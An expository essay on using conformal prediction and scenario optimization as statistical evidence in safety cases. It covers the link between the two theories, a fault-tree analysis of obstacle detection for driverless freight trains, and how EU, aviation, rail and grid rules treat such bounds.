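In scenario optimization, an operator draws m independent samples of, say, wind forecast errors and finds the cheapest dispatch that respects every limit in all of them. The classical theory assumes that the problem is convex, which means that any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. If the plan has d adjustable quantities, the probability that it fails in a new sample is, on average, at most

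d / (m + 1).

The proof resembles the ranking argument for conformal prediction. If we add the new sample to the original m samples and optimize again, at most d of the m + 1 samples determine the plan, meaning that removing any one of them would change it. If the new sample is not one of these, the plan is the same with or without it, so the original plan also works for the new sample. By exchangeability, the new sample is one of these with probability at most d/(m + 1).

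A plan with 50 adjustable quantities and a target of 5% needs 999 samples. A conformal margin needs only 19 for the same target because the engineer uses them to set a single number, after fixing everything else with other data.

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, proved that each theory can reproduce central results of the other. To derive scenario optimization results from conformal prediction, they assume a convex problem in which exactly d samples determine the optimal plan, and they score each sample by how close it brings that plan to breaking a limit. The conformal prediction set at risk level d/(m + 1) is then the set of conditions in which the plan works.

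Conversely, choosing a conformal threshold is a scenario problem with one adjustable quantity. The user discards the r largest of the m scores and finds the smallest number that is at least as large as all the others. A new score exceeds this number with probability (r + 1)/(m + 1). In the first example, discarding nine of the 99 forecast errors gives 10/100, the 10% that the engineer chose. The spread across calibration sets follows the same Beta distribution in both theories.

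*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) extends the first direction to plans that ignore r of the samples, for instance because they are too expensive to satisfy. The average failure probability is then at most (r + d)/(m + 1), provided that the plan stays the same when we remove any sample that is neither ignored nor needed to determine the plan.

He also gives a simple rule for combining high-probability guarantees. Suppose three line margins each have a miss rate of at most 1%, and each guarantee has a 2% chance of being wrong. Then the chance that at least one margin misses is at most 3%, and this combined guarantee has at most a 6% chance of being wrong. The rule does not require the lines to be independent, so it is useful for a system with many parts.

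*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) finds that conformal and scenario methods give identical bounds when their parameters match, although the guarantees have different interpretations. A regulator who receives both bounds from the same data should therefore not count them as two independent pieces of evidence. Both bounds fail if the data do not represent future conditions.

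### Obstacle detection on driverless freight trains

A fault tree traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses one to assess cameras used to detect obstacles ahead of driverless freight trains running at up to 120 kilometres per hour. The dangerous event is a report that the track is clear when there is an obstacle.

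The obstacle detection design has three modules, each with one channel that uses a neural network and one that uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules agree.

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the two channels fail independently, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of them.
2. If the modules also fail independently, all three miss the same obstacle with probability 0.0016³, or about four in a billion.
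3. The train meets an obstacle or has degraded camera images twice in 24 hours. The dangerous event therefore happens about 3.4 times in ten billion hours.

Gleirscher and colleagues adopted a tolerable rate of one in ten million hours, which is about 300 times higher. On the same assumptions, a single module would exceed that rate by a factor of more than a thousand.

This result depends almost entirely on the six channels failing independently. Suppose one obstacle in 1,000, such as a dark object on an unlit track, is invisible to all six. The dangerous event would then happen once every 12,000 hours, about 830 times the tolerable rate. To meet the target, such shared failures must affect fewer than about one obstacle in 830,000. Demonstrating this directly with 90% confidence would require testing about 1.9 million obstacles without a shared failure.

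Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of independence instead. For each image, software identifies the pixels each channel relied on, and the test looks for a relationship between the two sets. I find this unconvincing as evidence about rare shared failures, because two channels can use different parts of an image and still both miss a dark object. Gleirscher and colleagues also acknowledge that the European rail standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, not against flaws in a trained network.

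A conformal bound could supply the 4% in the first step. Conformal risk control needs at least 24 obstacles for that level. A high-probability bound needs at least 57 at δ = 0.1, but it suits a fault tree better because it describes the particular detector in use. Neither bound shows whether the channels fail together. Engineers could calibrate the whole six-channel system instead, but they would then need millions of obstacles, which the fault tree was meant to avoid.

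### Where a conformal bound fits in a safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A conformal bound belongs under evidence. The paper also reports the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review.

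Conformal guarantees can provide evidence for one component of a system, and bounding the miss rate of a camera channel is a natural use. The engineer should limit the guarantee's stated scope to the railway lines, weather and equipment in the calibration data. The engineer must also explain how the unit of calibration, such as a single image, relates to the hazard.

If the interval for a line's flow extends above the line's limit, the software can pass the decision to an operator or a simpler controller. The failure rate can be higher among the cases the software keeps than it is overall, as with the vehicle controllers built from written requests, so the engineer should calibrate the rule on the cases it keeps. She also needs separate evidence that the operator has enough time and that the simpler controller is safe.

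Engineers can monitor the safety case itself by counting misses during operation and comparing them with the rate claimed in the safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) presents a related method for updating confidence in a safety argument while the system is running. It cites UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that requires every claim to be supported by evidence based on objective data. A rising miss rate would be a reason to withdraw a claim, but for rare failures the warning would come too late.

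A conformal bound covers only the loss that engineers choose to measure. If a railway calibrates a detector on people, cars and fallen trees, a washed-out section of track adds nothing to the measured loss, because there is no obstacle to miss. The bound can therefore be correct even if the washout derails a train. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest a test for unknown obstacle types, based on how many random images it takes to find at least one example of every type. But this test can't discover a type that is missing from the image database, so people who know the railway still have to identify such hazards.

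### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in managing and operating road traffic or supplying electricity. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, allow for human oversight and declare how accurate their systems are. They must also test the systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. A conformal risk level could be such a threshold, but the Act neither mentions conformal prediction nor treats any statistical bound as sufficient.

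These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including road traffic and electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Cars, trains and aircraft are largely exempt from the Act's direct requirements, but the EU must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules for these vehicles.

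The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In its 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not law, EASA asks applicants for numerical bounds on how well a model will perform on data it has not seen. It also asks for monitoring that checks whether inputs stay within the conditions the model was designed for. Conformal methods could contribute to both, but they would still have to meet the failure targets for aircraft systems.

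Rail standards were further behind when Gleirscher and colleagues wrote in 2023. The main European standards, including EN 50128 and EN 50129, did not consider functions based on machine learning and did not yet cover driverless trains on open lines. They therefore used UL 4600 for the learned part. UL 4600 gives no numerical failure targets, so Gleirscher and colleagues took theirs from research on railway risk.

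Grid rules allow the least use of statistical bounds. The EU's guideline on operating transmission systems requires operators to check a list of possible outages against the N-1 criterion. In North America, operators must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Under these rules, a 90% or even a 99.9% guarantee cannot replace the required checks. A conformal bound could still help operators choose which switching actions to simulate first, because they would run the full check before carrying out any action.

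### Is the evidence credible in an emergency?

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that conformal methods provide practical evidence because they are simple, fast enough to use during operation, and applicable to any learned model. The size of such systems makes exhaustive checking difficult. The alternatives also rely on assumptions that are hard to test, such as an accurate simulator or independent failures. A detector's calibrated error rate may be the best evidence available to an engineer who can't look inside it.

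The main objection to conformal guarantees is that exchangeability is least plausible in an emergency. A grid that has just lost two lines in a storm may be in a state that no calibration case resembles. A physical simulation can still calculate the flows in that state, and a worst-case proof still applies if it covers the new layout and level of demand. Even perfect exchangeability would not be enough, because a marginal guarantee limits only the average risk across all cases and can hold even if the safety margin fails in every emergency.

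I think the objection rules out using a conformal bound as the main evidence for a controller that acts in emergencies. The objection is much weaker when the controller handles only routine conditions and something else takes over outside them. In that case, the rule for when to take over should not depend on the conformal bound. For example, a grid operator could list the layouts and ranges of demand that are well represented in the calibration data, and let the learned controller act only within them.
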